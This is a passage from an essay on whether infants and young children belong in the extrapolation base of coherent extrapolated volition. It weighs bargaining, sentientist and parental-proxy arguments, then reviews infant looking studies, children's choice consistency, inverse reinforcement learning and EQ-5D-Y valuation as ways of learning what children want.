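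Bargaining might not even include all adults on similar terms. Another participant in the discussion expects a few powerful people to make an improvised deal that favours AI company employees and heads of state. Habryka replies that a deal so unequal would probably start a race that ruins the future for everyone. Nobody can test either prediction yet, but both depend on how people with power will react, and infants have no power.

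A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that any base is the obvious one. The commenter imagines five people who each propose a different rule. Here is what their rules would probably mean for three beings the comment does not discuss:

| Who proposes the rule | Who gets weight | Newborn | Dog | Someone who died last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Every living person, equally | In | Out | Out |
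| Bob | Every creature whose wishes a system can plausibly extrapolate | In, if the system can do it | In, if the system can do it | Perhaps, from records |
| Carol, who is rich | People in proportion to their current influence | Almost no weight | Out | Out |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived, equally | In | Out | In |
| Evelyn, who has many children | People who would have existed in future generations | Unclear | Out | Out |

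The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule is to give each individual just enough influence that they gain nothing by fighting. An equal share for everyone would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to obstruct it. This is a strong objection to defending equality as a bargain. The commenter's rule would give a newborn nothing, since she would not fight even if her share were zero.

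Arbital's own proposal gives extra power to people who contributed to the project, as a safeguard in case 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would happily create artificial people and enslave them. The system could also extrapolate the contributors' wishes, weighted by contribution, and let them accept or reject humanity's plan as a whole. If they rejected it, the system would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would have them ignore everyone else if they had the power to. The contributors would then vote on the second plan, and if they rejected that too, the system would shut down. A baby would be included in the first extrapolation but could not vote on either plan, because she contributed nothing.

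Bargaining, then, gives at most one reason to include infants, which is that the adults who love them insist on it. Anyone who thinks an unwanted orphan should also be included has to appeal to the moral ground and explain how far it extends.

### Should every sentient being be in the base?

The utilitarian writer Tomasik, in *CEV*, calls the choice of whose minds to include "totally arbitrary". He asks why animals, the dead, and humans who might have been born but were not should be left out, and says that designers put their own values into the process wherever they draw the line. But he would also like to keep out some human values, such as those of people who think sinful children should burn forever. One reader replied that an incomplete procedure is not a wholly arbitrary one. CEV still rules out a great many possible aims, even before anyone decides whose minds to include. That is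 a fair reply, but it does little for those who are then left out.

*Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes counting the preferences of every sentient being and every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Newborns easily qualify, since most specialists think they are conscious. Their inclusion doesn't depend on whether they are persons, which species they belong to or whether their parents would object to their being left out. This is probably the simplest moral case for including infants.

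The argument for the proposal starts with a system that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. After long reflection, the men might decide to care equally about women, but they might not, and few people would accept that risk if the system could extrapolate the wishes of all humans instead. Extrapolating only human wishes imposes a similar and probably larger risk on animals, because people tend to care less about beings that are unlike them. Humans already cause a great deal of suffering through factory farming for a fairly small benefit. If a powerful system helped humanity spread into space, the suffering could become enormous.

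This comparison is persuasive about the danger of relying on other people's goodwill, but less so as a complete analogy. A base of men alone fails because women matter morally and because they could refuse to cooperate. Only the moral objection applies to a base that leaves out animals. Someone who thinks a base should be a workable agreement among the powerful could therefore reject a base of men alone and accept one without animals, but by the same reasoning they could also accept one without infants.

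Opponents of the sentientist proposal worry about what animals would want. In the *Moral Alignment* discussion, one participant asks whether a base of half humans and half spiders would be better than one of humans alone, given how spiders eat. Predators and prey also seem to want opposite things. A defender can answer that the system would act on what a spider would want with far greater knowledge and understanding, not on what the spider wants now. The system would do the same for humans, who cannot work out their own extrapolated wishes either. But it is hard to know what such understanding would mean for a spider. A spider that understood ethics might have so little in common with the original that its wishes would no longer be the spider's in any useful sense.

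Defenders of infants have to take this reply seriously, because a newborn cannot understand ethics either. The difference is that most newborns will grow into people who can. People dispute whether that later adult's wishes belong to the newborn, but a newborn normally develops into someone who has them.

Another participant fears that an impartial system might care so much about shrimp that it decides to get rid of humans. Whether that fear is reasonable depends on what "good for all beings" means. A system that seeks the greatest total good could sacrifice humans to benefit a much larger number of shrimp. A rule against leaving anyone worse off would prevent this, but it might also stop the system from doing almost anything, since most large changes make somebody worse off. According to the sentientist proposal's own defence, practical difficulties could outweigh the reasons for building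 such a system, so a reader could accept those reasons without concluding that developers should try to build it.

Julian Bradshaw would include sapient beings who are like humans, a middle position between including all humans and including all sentient beings. As a rough test, Bradshaw asks whether a being would fit into the Federation in *Star Trek*, where many intelligent species live together. A newborn would pass only because of her species or what she will become, so this position, like one based on personhood, makes it harder to explain why infants are included.

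### Will those who care protect those left out?

Those who favor counting only humans' preferences often reply that animals do not need standing, because some of the humans counted care about them. Arbital adds that once a superintelligence can provide almost anything, most people will have little to gain from hurting animals. Even a small minority that strongly opposes it could then get its way, by using much of its members' limited influence on that one issue.

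This seems plausible for factory farming. Most people who buy cheap chicken want the meat, not the bird's suffering. If a system could make equally good meat without a bird, the minority who object to factory farming would face little opposition. A reader of Tomasik's essay similarly notes that the public that buys factory-farmed meat also passes laws against animal cruelty.

It is less plausible when the suffering comes with something people value for its own sake. Many people love wild nature, where animals often starve or eat one another alive. A reply in the same discussion notes that hundreds of organisations were working to preserve the environment at the time, and basically none to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If people on reflection wanted to fill other planets with forests and wildlife, those who objected would be opposing something many others wanted very much.

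Relying on strong minorities is also risky, because cruel people can have strong preferences too. In a note that Arbital added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one version of CEV, in which delegates for every person negotiate over what the system will do. If they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If a good future scores 1 and hell scores −100, the value to everybody else of letting chance decide is

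0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would do better to let the cruel 1% have every resource in return for a promise not to harm anyone. Yudkowsky agrees that this is enough reason not to start the negotiation that way.

Cederborg's post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, suggests a possible fix. The system would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. This would stop the cruel minority, because the people they want to hurt would not approve. But the rule protects only members of the base, so it would not block a stranger's wish to hurt a toddler outside it. Her safety would depend on whether enough members cared about her.

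Habryka thinks the question of animals can wait until we are wiser, or until a system running CEV can help answer it. Bradshaw replies that this may be too late, because those left out would have no say in the answer. The danger is probably smaller for infants, since every adult was once an infant and many have children. But infants who were left out would also have no say, and how much that matters depends on how well adults would represent them.

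### Are parents enough?

Baum writes that leaving out children, about a quarter of humanity, is arguably unfair in itself and could also bias the system's values. For example, young people are generally more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people than their elders, which could matter if an AI system polices public behaviour. But he suspects that the exclusion would do little harm if parents have standing, since they invest so much in their children.

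Parents are good representatives of their children for some purposes. Nearly all of them want their children to be healthy, safe and well fed, and they usually know better than any stranger what makes their baby cry. A system that learned only from adults would probably still protect infants from hunger and disease, but it would have more trouble where the interests of parents and children differ.

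Baum's own example is one such case. A gay fifteen-year-old whose parents disapprove of homosexuality gains little from having their views counted, at least on this subject. They may love him and sincerely believe that a system should discourage the way he wants to live. An infant has no opinion about it yet, but she may grow up to disagree with her parents just as deeply, after their opinions have shaped the system.

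Another difficulty is that people discount what happens later, which is why Baum thinks future generations need standing of their own. But a newborn's life also lies mostly in the future. If a mother discounted by 3% a year, she would give a harm to her newborn daughter at sixty only about 17% of the weight of the same harm today. Many parents surely care more than this about their children's later lives, and CEV might correct a discount that they would reject after thinking about it. A system that learned from ordinary behaviour would not make this correction.

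Some children have no parents, or have parents who abuse them. For them, Baum's condition fails, or it gives influence to the people they need protection from. Other adults may speak up for these children, but critics find the same appeal to other people's goodwill inadequate for animals.

Parents would also have to use some of their own influence to protect their children. If everyone in the base gets one share and the base includes children, a couple with three young children has five shares as a family, while a couple with none has two. If the base includes only adults, each couple has two shares, but the parents must use theirs for five people. Arbital defends a similar arrangement for people who care about animals, arguing that programmers should not favour one person's concerns over another's. Whether the arrangement is fair here depends on whether a child is one of her parents' concerns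 or a separate member of society.

Including children has the drawback of giving more influence to groups with many children. Tomasik makes a related point about Catholics, who are more numerous because their religion discouraged birth control. If parents cast their children's shares, those with large families could give their own opinions more weight. Fixing the base at a past date would remove the incentive to have children in order to gain influence, but groups that already had many children would keep their advantage.

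Giving parents standing is different from making them proxies. A parent with standing expresses her own wishes, some of which are about her child. A parent acting as a proxy is supposed to report what the child wants, or would want, even when the parent disagrees. Baum discusses proxies for future people and for things that cannot feel, such as plants, and asks who should get the role and how to measure what they report. An absent voter can choose a proxy she trusts, but a baby cannot choose her parents. If we leave children out and rely on their parents, we never have to ask whether the parents represent them well.

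Baum's claim seems right about a baby's basic needs in a loving family, but much weaker for older children, children without such a family, and decisions whose effects arrive decades later. It also depends on the fact that most people love their children.

### A species that eats its young

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* imagines a species without that kind of love. Humans meet intelligent aliens who have huge numbers of children and eat nearly all of them. The adults consider this a moral duty, and anyone who hides a child breaks the group's code. The children are conscious. They play and explore, and they run when their parents come to eat them.

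Suppose these aliens built a system to carry out their own CEV. Readers of the story have argued over what it would do. The answer may depend on whom they put in the base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 adults have 100,000 young and will eat 99,000 of them:

| Extrapolation base | Members | Share whom the adults eat |
|---|---|---|
| Living adults | 1,000 | None |
| All living members of the species | 101,000 | 98% |
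| Everyone the species has ever produced | All past and present members | About 99% |

If the base includes only adults, the system might find almost perfect agreement that the eating should continue. If it also includes the young, nearly all its members have an overwhelming reason to want the eating to stop. The aliens could run the same procedure with equal care and get opposite results, depending on who is in the base.

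The bargaining argument favours the adults, because they build the system and the young cannot stop them. Giving parents standing does not help the children, because their parents want to eat them. Cederborg's rule applies only to those in the base. If the young were included, it would save them, because an adult's wish to eat a child shows no concern for the child's well-being and the child would not approve of it.

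Reflection might change the adults' minds. One reader suggests asking the aliens to choose their customs before knowing which of them they would be. Very few would accept a 99% chance of a horrible death as a child for a 1% chance of joining in the tradition as an adult. Another reader objects that aliens, unlike us, may not value survival above their moral code. CEV also doesn't include this test. It is based on what the adults would want if they knew more, and they already know what happens to the children.

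*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* disputes the common belief that Putin would still do terrible things with the world if he became wiser, could learn any fact he wanted and no longer had to hold on to power. If even one ruthless man's extrapolated wishes would turn out fairly well, leaving children out of a base of several billion adults might hardly matter. This may be true of humans, because many of their cruelties depend on fear, rivalry or false beliefs. But it is a guess about human psychology, and nobody can check it before choosing the base.

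Even putting the alien children in the base may not protect them. They run away partly because they have not yet developed the adults' moral feelings. If the system worked out what each child would want as a fully developed adult, it might conclude that the child would also approve of the eating. The system would then reach the same answer with the 100,000 children included as with the 1,000 adults alone. Including the children would protect them only if the system gave some weight to what they want while they are still children.

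## What do young children want, and how can anyone know?

A system can give weight to what children want while they are still children only if it can find out what that is. Baum counts votes, survey answers, spending, behaviour and brain scans as ways of measuring adults' views. A newborn cannot vote, answer surveys or spend money, which leaves behaviour and brain scans. Baum sees a similar problem with cows and frogs. Designers can watch and scan these animals, but must make sweeping assumptions to interpret the results, because no human knows what it is like to be a cow. Nobody remembers being a newborn either, but a newborn has a human brain and will show more clearly what she wants as she grows.

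Infant researchers also use "preference" loosely. In laboratory studies, they say a baby "prefers" one picture to another if she looks at it longer, which may or may not mean she wants anything.

### Where babies look

In a typical looking test, a baby sees two pictures side by side and researchers time how long she looks at each. *Variations in face experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic affect infants' preference* describes a test with her mother's face and a stranger's. A cartoon and a beep draw her attention to the middle of a screen. As soon as she looks, the experimenter replaces the cartoon with the two faces for 15 seconds. The faces then swap sides, in case she prefers looking to the left. Afterwards, an observer who doesn't know which face was where adds up the looking times from the video, frame by frame, and a second observer repeats part of the work as a check.

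This method works from birth. *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth* reports a test in which 130 newborns could look at a face or an object. On average, they spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face. The effect is well established but small. If the babies' scores followed a bell curve, about 40% of them looked longer at the object, so someone who assumed that a particular newborn preferred the face would be wrong about two times in five.

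Researchers can also measure how a newborn sucks on a dummy while she listens. Silvestri, Polver and colleagues (2025), in *Newborns’ attention to socio-emotional prosodic cues from voices*, used this method to study newborns' attention to a nursery rhyme spoken by an actress, hummed by the same actress, and spoken by a synthesizer.

Researchers poorly understand why infants look longer at one thing than another, according to *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large study of this problem. Infants sometimes look longer at what is familiar and sometimes at what is new. A popular model holds that they look longer at the familiar until they have taken it in, then move on to the new. Because the model doesn't specify exactly when they switch, a researcher can use it to explain either result after the fact. A baby who stares at a stranger may be curious, bored with her mother's photograph or slightly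 alarmed, so a long look doesn't necessarily mean that she likes what she sees.

Reaching is closer to a choice, because the baby ends up holding one object and not the other. But very young babies cannot reach reliably, and each test usually gives only one answer per child. Researchers also have to vary the colours and positions of the objects, since a baby may reach for one just because it is yellow.

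### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known reaching experiment suggested that babies care about how others behave. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the original experiment, published by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom in 2007. Babies aged six and ten months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. One character, the helper, bumped the climber up the hill, and another, the hinderer, bumped it down. After watching these events repeatedly, the babies could reach for either character, and at both ages they tended to choose the helper.

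If this is right, babies who cannot yet talk already prefer some ways of treating people to others. Their preferences would then concern more than milk and warmth, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to take an AI system's aims partly from infants.

Critics offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced after it reached the top, and babies might like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin tested this by comparing the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber looked toward the top of the hill as though trying to get there. Hamlin concluded that the climber's gaze, not the bouncing, explained the babies' choices.

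Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice, without success, to replicate a related study in which 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another to open a box. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, showing animated videos to babies aged 14 to 16 months. Of the 32 babies, 16 reached for the helper.

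Dozens of laboratories then ran the hill experiment on hundreds of infants, following a common plan. The resulting paper, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, reports evidence against the preference in this experiment and concludes that the effect is weaker than previously estimated, absent, or later to develop.

The idea still has support, partly because researchers have tested it in other ways. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used a show in which a bear drops a ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. The babies watched at home over a video call. In the first experiment, 22 of 24 looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the other. Woo and colleagues also cite analyses that pool many earlier studies, including failed replications, and still find an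 overall preference for helpers.

For the hill scenario, the large joint study probably deserves more weight than these pooled analyses. Researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing, so pooling published results can exaggerate an effect. The laboratories in the joint study committed to reporting whatever they found, but they tested only the hill scenario. Babies may understand a stolen ball better than a failed climb, or may look longer at a helper without being more likely to reach for one.

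Even the positive result applies to unusually simple characters. In a second experiment with 48 babies, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. In one planned analysis, the babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, but it received 54% of their looking time, which was not clearly different from half. They showed no sign of noticing the change. In a third experiment, the odd action came first, and babies showed no preference. Most people a baby knows are sometimes kind and sometimes not, so it would be hard to tell from such tests which of them she favours.

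The youngest babies in this research were five days old. For *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed them two looping cartoons of plain grey balls. In one, a ball tried to move up a slope and another pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping. In a control version, where the first ball lay still and so had no apparent goal, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 more newborns and, again, 14 looked longer at the helping. The repeat had no control group because the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns.

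The control makes it less likely that the babies just liked upward movement. However, the effect is suspiciously large. These newborns spent about 60% of their looking time on the helping cartoon, while the 130 newborns in the other study spent only 55% of theirs on a human face. Helping may interest newborns more than faces do, but small experiments that find an effect often overstate it. Even if later work confirms the result, a newborn who watches one cartoon for longer doesn't necessarily want anybody to be helped.

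### Do children choose consistently?

By about seven, children can choose from written lists, and researchers can check whether their choices are consistent. Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, which works only if the choices do not contradict each other. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) tested the consistency of choices involving potato chips and fruit juice among 31 second graders aged about 7, 42 sixth graders aged about 11, and 55 university students.

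Everyone received 11 lists, each offering three to seven combinations of the two snacks, and circled a favourite on every list. The experimenters then picked one list and gave each participant the combination they had circled on it, so a child who answered carelessly could miss out on the snacks she wanted.

Suppose a girl picks 3 juices and 2 bags of chips from a list that also offers 2 juices and 4 bags. From another list, she picks 2 juices and 3 bags when she could have had 4 juices and 2 bags. Both choices look sensible, but they conflict if she always likes more of each snack:

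1. Her first choice shows that she likes 3 juices and 2 bags better than 2 juices and 4 bags. That must be better than 2 juices and 3 bags, which has one bag less.
2. Her second choice shows that she likes 2 juices and 3 bags better than 4 juices and 2 bags. That must be better than 3 juices and 2 bags, which has one juice less.

So she likes each combination better than the other, which is impossible. Harbaugh and colleagues counted how many of each person's 11 choices were part of such a conflict. They compared the results with random choices by a computer that picked each option as often as the participants did overall.

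| Group | Average number of conflicting choices | Share with no conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 26% |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 62% |
| University students | 2.0 | 65% |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 2% |

The seven-year-olds' choices were far from random, and the eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as the students. The younger children's mistakes were also mostly small. By one measure, inconsistency wasted about 7% of second graders' budgets and about 6% of students', compared with at least 25% for random choice.

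Consistent choices do not always show what someone wants. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics graduate students and professors as their adult comparison group. Most of them knew the theory and cared more about avoiding embarrassing mistakes than about getting the snacks they liked, so they picked only the extreme options, which they knew would pass the consistency test. A seven-year-old who is trying to get the right amount of juice may reveal more about her preferences than a professor with a perfect score, even if she contradicts herself twice.

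Consistency doesn't separate children from animals either. In experiments that Harbaugh and colleagues describe, 87% of rats and 81% of pigeons took less of a food when it required more presses of a lever, even after the experimenters made up for the reduction in how much the animals could get overall. This test is much easier than the one with the lists, but it shows that animals' choices have some order too.

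The results are only indirect evidence about younger children. Conflicts became rarer between ages 7 and 11, so a four-year-old who could follow the instructions would probably have more of them. A designer who wanted to learn her preferences from her choices would have to decide how to handle the contradictions among them.

### Do early preferences last?

Some apparent contradictions are changes of mind. A boy who demands the red cup at breakfast and the blue cup at lunch may have wanted different cups at different times. Harbaugh and colleagues had everyone choose from all 11 lists in one sitting so that changes in taste would not be mistaken for inconsistency. Even so, when participants could revise their answers a few minutes later, second graders changed two on average, while university students changed fewer than one. Among second graders who started with the same number of conflicts,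 those who changed more answers ended up with fewer conflicts. So asking a young child twice may be worthwhile, because her second answer may be better.

Measurements of infants' preferences are often unstable. Babies on average prefer *infant-directed speech*, the slow, sing-song way many adults talk to them. *Testing the relationship between preferences for infant directed speech and vocabulary development* (2024), a study in 21 laboratories, found no link between the strength of this preference and a child's later vocabulary, using data on 341 children at 18 months and 327 at 24 months. One possible reason is that the test has low *test-retest reliability*, meaning that a baby who shows a strong preference in one session may show a weak one in the next.

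A group average can be reliable even when individual scores are not. Suppose every baby has a 60% chance of looking longer at a face each time researchers test her. About 60% of any large group will look longer at the face each week, but knowing which babies did so this week won't help predict which will do so next week. An AI system could therefore learn from such experiments that babies tend to like faces and sing-song voices, but learn almost nothing about what a particular baby likes.

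A system in the baby's home could collect far more evidence than a laboratory gets in 90 seconds, and could average out much of the noise. But the baby would be growing up during that time, so six months of observations might give an accurate picture of what she liked three months ago rather than what she likes now.

### Reading a goal from behaviour

A household robot would have to infer what a toddler wants from what she does, because it cannot give her a printed list to choose from. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. The robot starts with several goals she might have and a probability for each. It calculates how likely her actions would be under each goal, then raises the probability of the goals that best predict her behaviour.

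The calculation needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The usual one is that people are roughly rational, so they are more likely to do something the better it serves their goal, but sometimes make random mistakes. In symbols,

P(action a, given goal g) = e^(β·U(a, g)) / the sum of e^(β·U(a′, g)) over every available action a′.

Here U(a, g) measures how well action a serves goal g, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If β is zero, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she almost never makes a mistake. With two actions, the formula has the same form as the one developers use to fit a reward model to annotators' choices.

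Suppose Ana, who is three, keeps her crackers in a red tin and her crayons in a blue one. While she is in the garden, her father swaps the contents. She comes back and opens the red tin. The robot saw the swap. Because it is nearly snack time, the robot starts with an 80% probability that she wants crackers and a 20% probability that she wants crayons. Let β be 1, and let U be 2 for opening the tin that holds what she wants and 0 for opening the other.

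| | Robot assumes Ana knows about the swap | Robot assumes she does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she opens the red tin if she wants crackers | 12% | 88% |
| Chance that she opens the red tin if she wants crayons | 88% | 12% |
| Robot's conclusion when she opens it | 65% likely to want crayons | 97% likely to want crackers |

If the robot assumes that Ana knows what it knows, it infers the wrong goal and offers her paper to draw on. This is the same mistake as handing Fred box A when he wants the diamond in box B. The robot can't tell what Ana wants from the movement of her hand alone, because a child who wants crackers and missed the swap acts just like a child who wants crayons and saw it. It needs other evidence, such as whether she was in the room during the swap or how she reacts to finding crayons.

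Poor self-control causes a more persistent error. Ana's father might give her one cracker and promise a second if she waits five minutes before eating it. She says she will wait, but eats it after one minute. A robot that assumes she is roughly rational will conclude that she would rather have one cracker now than wait for two. If she does the same every day, the robot will become more certain, because her mistakes all point the same way and don't cancel out over many observations, as random mistakes tend to.

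A designer could program the robot to expect young children to be impulsive. But then someone has to decide whether Ana's promise or her eating shows what she really wants, which is the problem Baum raised about the environmentalist who drives fast. The problem may be harder with a child. If Frankfurt is right that very young children do not care which of their desires they act on, Ana wanted two crackers and a minute later wanted the one in her hand, without failing to live up to a wish to be patient.

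To train a system to interpret a baby's cries or expressions, developers need labelled examples, and babies cannot supply the labels. If parents label each cry as hungry or tired, the system learns to predict what parents think the cry means. It might do this more reliably than an exhausted parent, but it would also learn any mistake that most parents make. Labelling each cry by what stopped it would be better, since that depends partly on the baby. Those labels could still be wrong, because a frightened baby may calm down when someone feeds her.

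### Asking somebody else

Baum proposes proxies for future people and ecosystems, whose views nobody can measure directly. Young children fall between these groups and adults, because they give some evidence of what they want but often not enough.

That evidence makes a parent's claims easier to check than those of someone who speaks for people not yet born. A mother who says her son loves carrots can be shown wrong when he spits them out, but people who will be born in 2200 can't correct someone who speaks for them today.

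Parents may also give a better answer than the child's behaviour does. Baum points out that designers could choose whichever way of measuring someone's views produces the better result, much as governments "nudge" people by making organ donation the default. When the toddler reaches for bleach, it is better to ask her father than to go by her behaviour. But a designer who picks a method because its answers are better has already decided what is good for the child.

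Health researchers routinely use proxies to answer for young children. The EQ-5D-Y is a short questionnaire about a child's health, covering walking, looking after oneself, usual activities, pain, and feeling worried or sad. According to *An investigation of age dependency in Dutch and Chinese values for EQ-5D-Y*, children can fill it in themselves from the age of eight, and a proxy can answer for those aged four to seven.

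A parent can see whether a child has trouble walking or dressing, but has to guess at the child's worries and much of her pain, so parents' reports of these are probably less accurate. An anxious parent may also see anxiety in the child that isn't there. Researchers can look for such errors by asking parents and children the same questions, but only if the children are old enough to answer. Even if parents are accurate about eight-year-olds, they might still be wrong about four-year-olds, who are worse at explaining what is the matter.

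### The imagined ten-year-old

The answers to the questionnaire describe a child's health but don't measure how bad each problem is. Health economists need to know this to calculate *quality-adjusted life-years*, which many health systems use to compare treatments. A year in perfect health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. In an invented example, a year with serious difficulty walking counts as 0.8, so a cure gains 0.2 for every year it lasts. If the same year counted as 0.7, the cure would gain 0.3, and a health system would have reason to pay 50% more for it.

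To value adults' health states, researchers ask adults to imagine being in those states themselves. For children's health, the standard procedure is to ask adults to imagine a ten-year-old in them. In one task, the adults choose between two descriptions of the child's health. In another, the *time trade-off*, they compare a longer life in poor health with a shorter one in good health. If 7 healthy years seem as good as 10 years in some state, that state gets a value of 0.7. Researchers then use the results for all the children the questionnaire covers, aged 4 to 15, although a four-year-old's life is very different from a ten-year-old's.

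*Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States* (Prevolnik Rupel, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the arguments for asking adults and for asking children. Adults vote and pay for the health system, while children have little experience of medical decisions, and younger children find some of the tasks too hard. In earlier research, children under seven struggled to rate health on a visual scale, and those aged 11 and under had trouble with questions about gambles. The argument for asking children is that they are the ones who have to live with the illness.

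Prevolnik Rupel and colleagues surveyed adults and 11- to 17-year-olds in Germany, Slovenia and Spain to find out whether it matters who is asked. The adults chose between health states for an imagined ten-year-old, and the adolescents chose for themselves. Each person also answered three check questions in which one state was plainly better. After removing people who rushed or failed these checks, the researchers kept 89% of the adolescents and 79% of the adults. Adolescents in Spain made more errors than adults there, but the overall results make it hard to justify excluding this age group as incompetent.

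Adolescents and adults mostly agreed about what matters. In Slovenia and Spain, adolescents cared relatively more than adults about walking and looking after themselves, and less about pain. In Germany, the differences in how much each kind of problem mattered were too small to be statistically reliable.

In this comparison, the adolescents differed from the adults both in age and in whose health they were considering. *Self vs. other, child vs. adult* notes that the perspective people take affects their answers, for reasons that remain unclear. Prevolnik Rupel and colleagues describe an Australian study in which adults answered once for themselves and once for a ten-year-old. Both times, the adults gave less weight to anxiety and depression, and more to pain, than Australian adolescents did, so imagining a child does not seem to fully explain the difference.

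None of this helps a five-year-old speak for herself, and competence is a better reason for excluding her than for excluding a fifteen-year-old. The argument about voting and paying tax is weaker for both ages. Researchers survey the general adult population, including people who pay little or no tax, so the rule in effect excludes people for being too young to vote. Like the bargaining argument for basing an AI system on adults alone, it gives control to those who already have it. *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L* lists two further concerns, whether adults can accurately represent what children experience and whether excluding children fails to respect their right to express their views.

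The adults' task also concerns children's interests more than their preferences, because the adults judge which state would be *better* for a ten-year-old. A girl with a bad knee may not want an operation that would make her miss a summer of swimming, though nearly every adult would choose it for her. The adults may be right about what is good for her, but a system that learned only from their answers would have no information about her wish to swim.

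## What would a child want if it knew more?

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a system would work out what the girl with the bad knee would want if she knew how the knee would feel at forty. It would not have to choose between her and the adults who imagine being in charge of her. Working out what a child would want is fairly easy to picture for a ten-year-old but harder for a baby, who has so few wishes to start from.

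### Extrapolating a baby on her own terms

Each clause of CEV improves on wishes that somebody already has, such as Fred's wish for a diamond or his hope to become someone who hates nobody. A six-month-old wants milk, warmth and a familiar voice. If a system gave her vast knowledge and faster thinking but changed nothing else, she might still want the same things and only become better at getting them.

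Yudkowsky fears that this would turn babies into "super-infants" rather than ordinary humans. He writes that the idea that a baby should grow up comes from "only genes and human parents" and is not in her mind at six months. He also worries that people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might lack the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued.

Babies watch faces, copy what people do and work hard at standing up. The wants behind this behavior lead toward an ordinary childhood, though babies don't know that. An AI system might extrapolate a baby's wish for company into a wish to understand people. But it might also read it as a wish for a machine that smiles at her all day, and it is hard to see what in her mind would settle which reading is better.

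Yudkowsky uses *distance* to measure how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred's wish about box B is a short distance away, because he would agree to it at once. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible. By this measure, almost every extrapolated wish is a long distance from a baby, including the wish not to drink bleach, because nobody can explain anything to her.

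Yudkowsky wants a system to give less weight to what people's future selves would want the more distant those selves are, and to discount their positive instructions much faster than their warnings. If people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, the system should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. This rule would let a system keep a baby away from bleach while giving it little authority to choose her religion. That seems a sensible default, but bringing up a child requires many positive decisions, starting with which language to speak to her.

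### Letting her grow up first

As a remedy, Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might one day define a range of minds fit to direct their own development, and require any mind outside that range to grow into it first. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further. He does not insist on this, since a civilisation of the thirty-second century might know far stranger minds than super-infants and see nothing wrong with letting babies direct their own development.

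He uses the example mainly to argue that a superintelligence should start by extrapolating humanity together, not each person alone. If it served everyone separately, nothing outside the baby would count unless her own extrapolated wishes referred to it, so her parents' hope that she will learn to talk would carry no weight. That hope would count in a joint extrapolation, though the majority could still decide later to give babies private universes of their own. In that case, Yudkowsky's Last Judge would have to look at the "weeping and bereft parents", read the philosophical justification and decide whether to switch the system off.

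This is a good reason not to extrapolate babies in isolation. It is a weaker reason to extrapolate everyone together, since a designer could serve people separately and add a rule that children must grow up first. Yudkowsky would object that programmers should not fix such a rule for all time. But a problem with his own solution is that if a baby's wishes add almost nothing to the joint result, adults decide what she will become, and including her in the extrapolation base makes hardly any difference. Among the aliens who eat their children, the young would still be eaten.

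### The three-year-old and the thirty-year-old

A child would contribute more if the system first worked out what kind of adult she would be. In *Stupid Questions Open Thread*, a discussion that began on LessWrong in 2011, one participant proposed simulating each young child's growth and then extrapolating the resulting adult. People would presumably find it easier to agree on an age than on whom to include. Another participant asked what the extra step was for, since extrapolation is already supposed to work out what people would want on reflection.

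The first participant answered that acting on a two-year-old's extrapolated wishes could be dangerous, because humans acquire morality as they develop and three-year-olds are more selfish than older people. CEV is based on what someone would want if she were more the person she wished to be, but a three-year-old may wish to be a dragon rather than a moral adult.

The second replied that a typical thirty-year-old's current wishes are also very far from anything a superintelligence could safely act on. If a method can bridge that gap, it can probably bridge the gap from a three-year-old's wishes too. Trusting it only with the adult would be like planning a teleporter from Boston to Denver but dismissing one to San Francisco because it is further away. Someone who knew how the teleporter worked might have a reason for the limit, but without a theory it is arbitrary. This participant also thought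 that a thirty-year-old who spent a year in a world built to her own extrapolated wishes would probably find it insane.

The teleporter is a good answer to the objection that three-year-olds are too far away, but adults also usually have opinions about which of their desires they would like to lose. The system can use a thirty-year-old's opinions of this kind to direct the extrapolation. If Frankfurt is right that very young children have no such opinions, the system has a starting point for a three-year-old but no direction, and a more powerful teleporter would not provide one.

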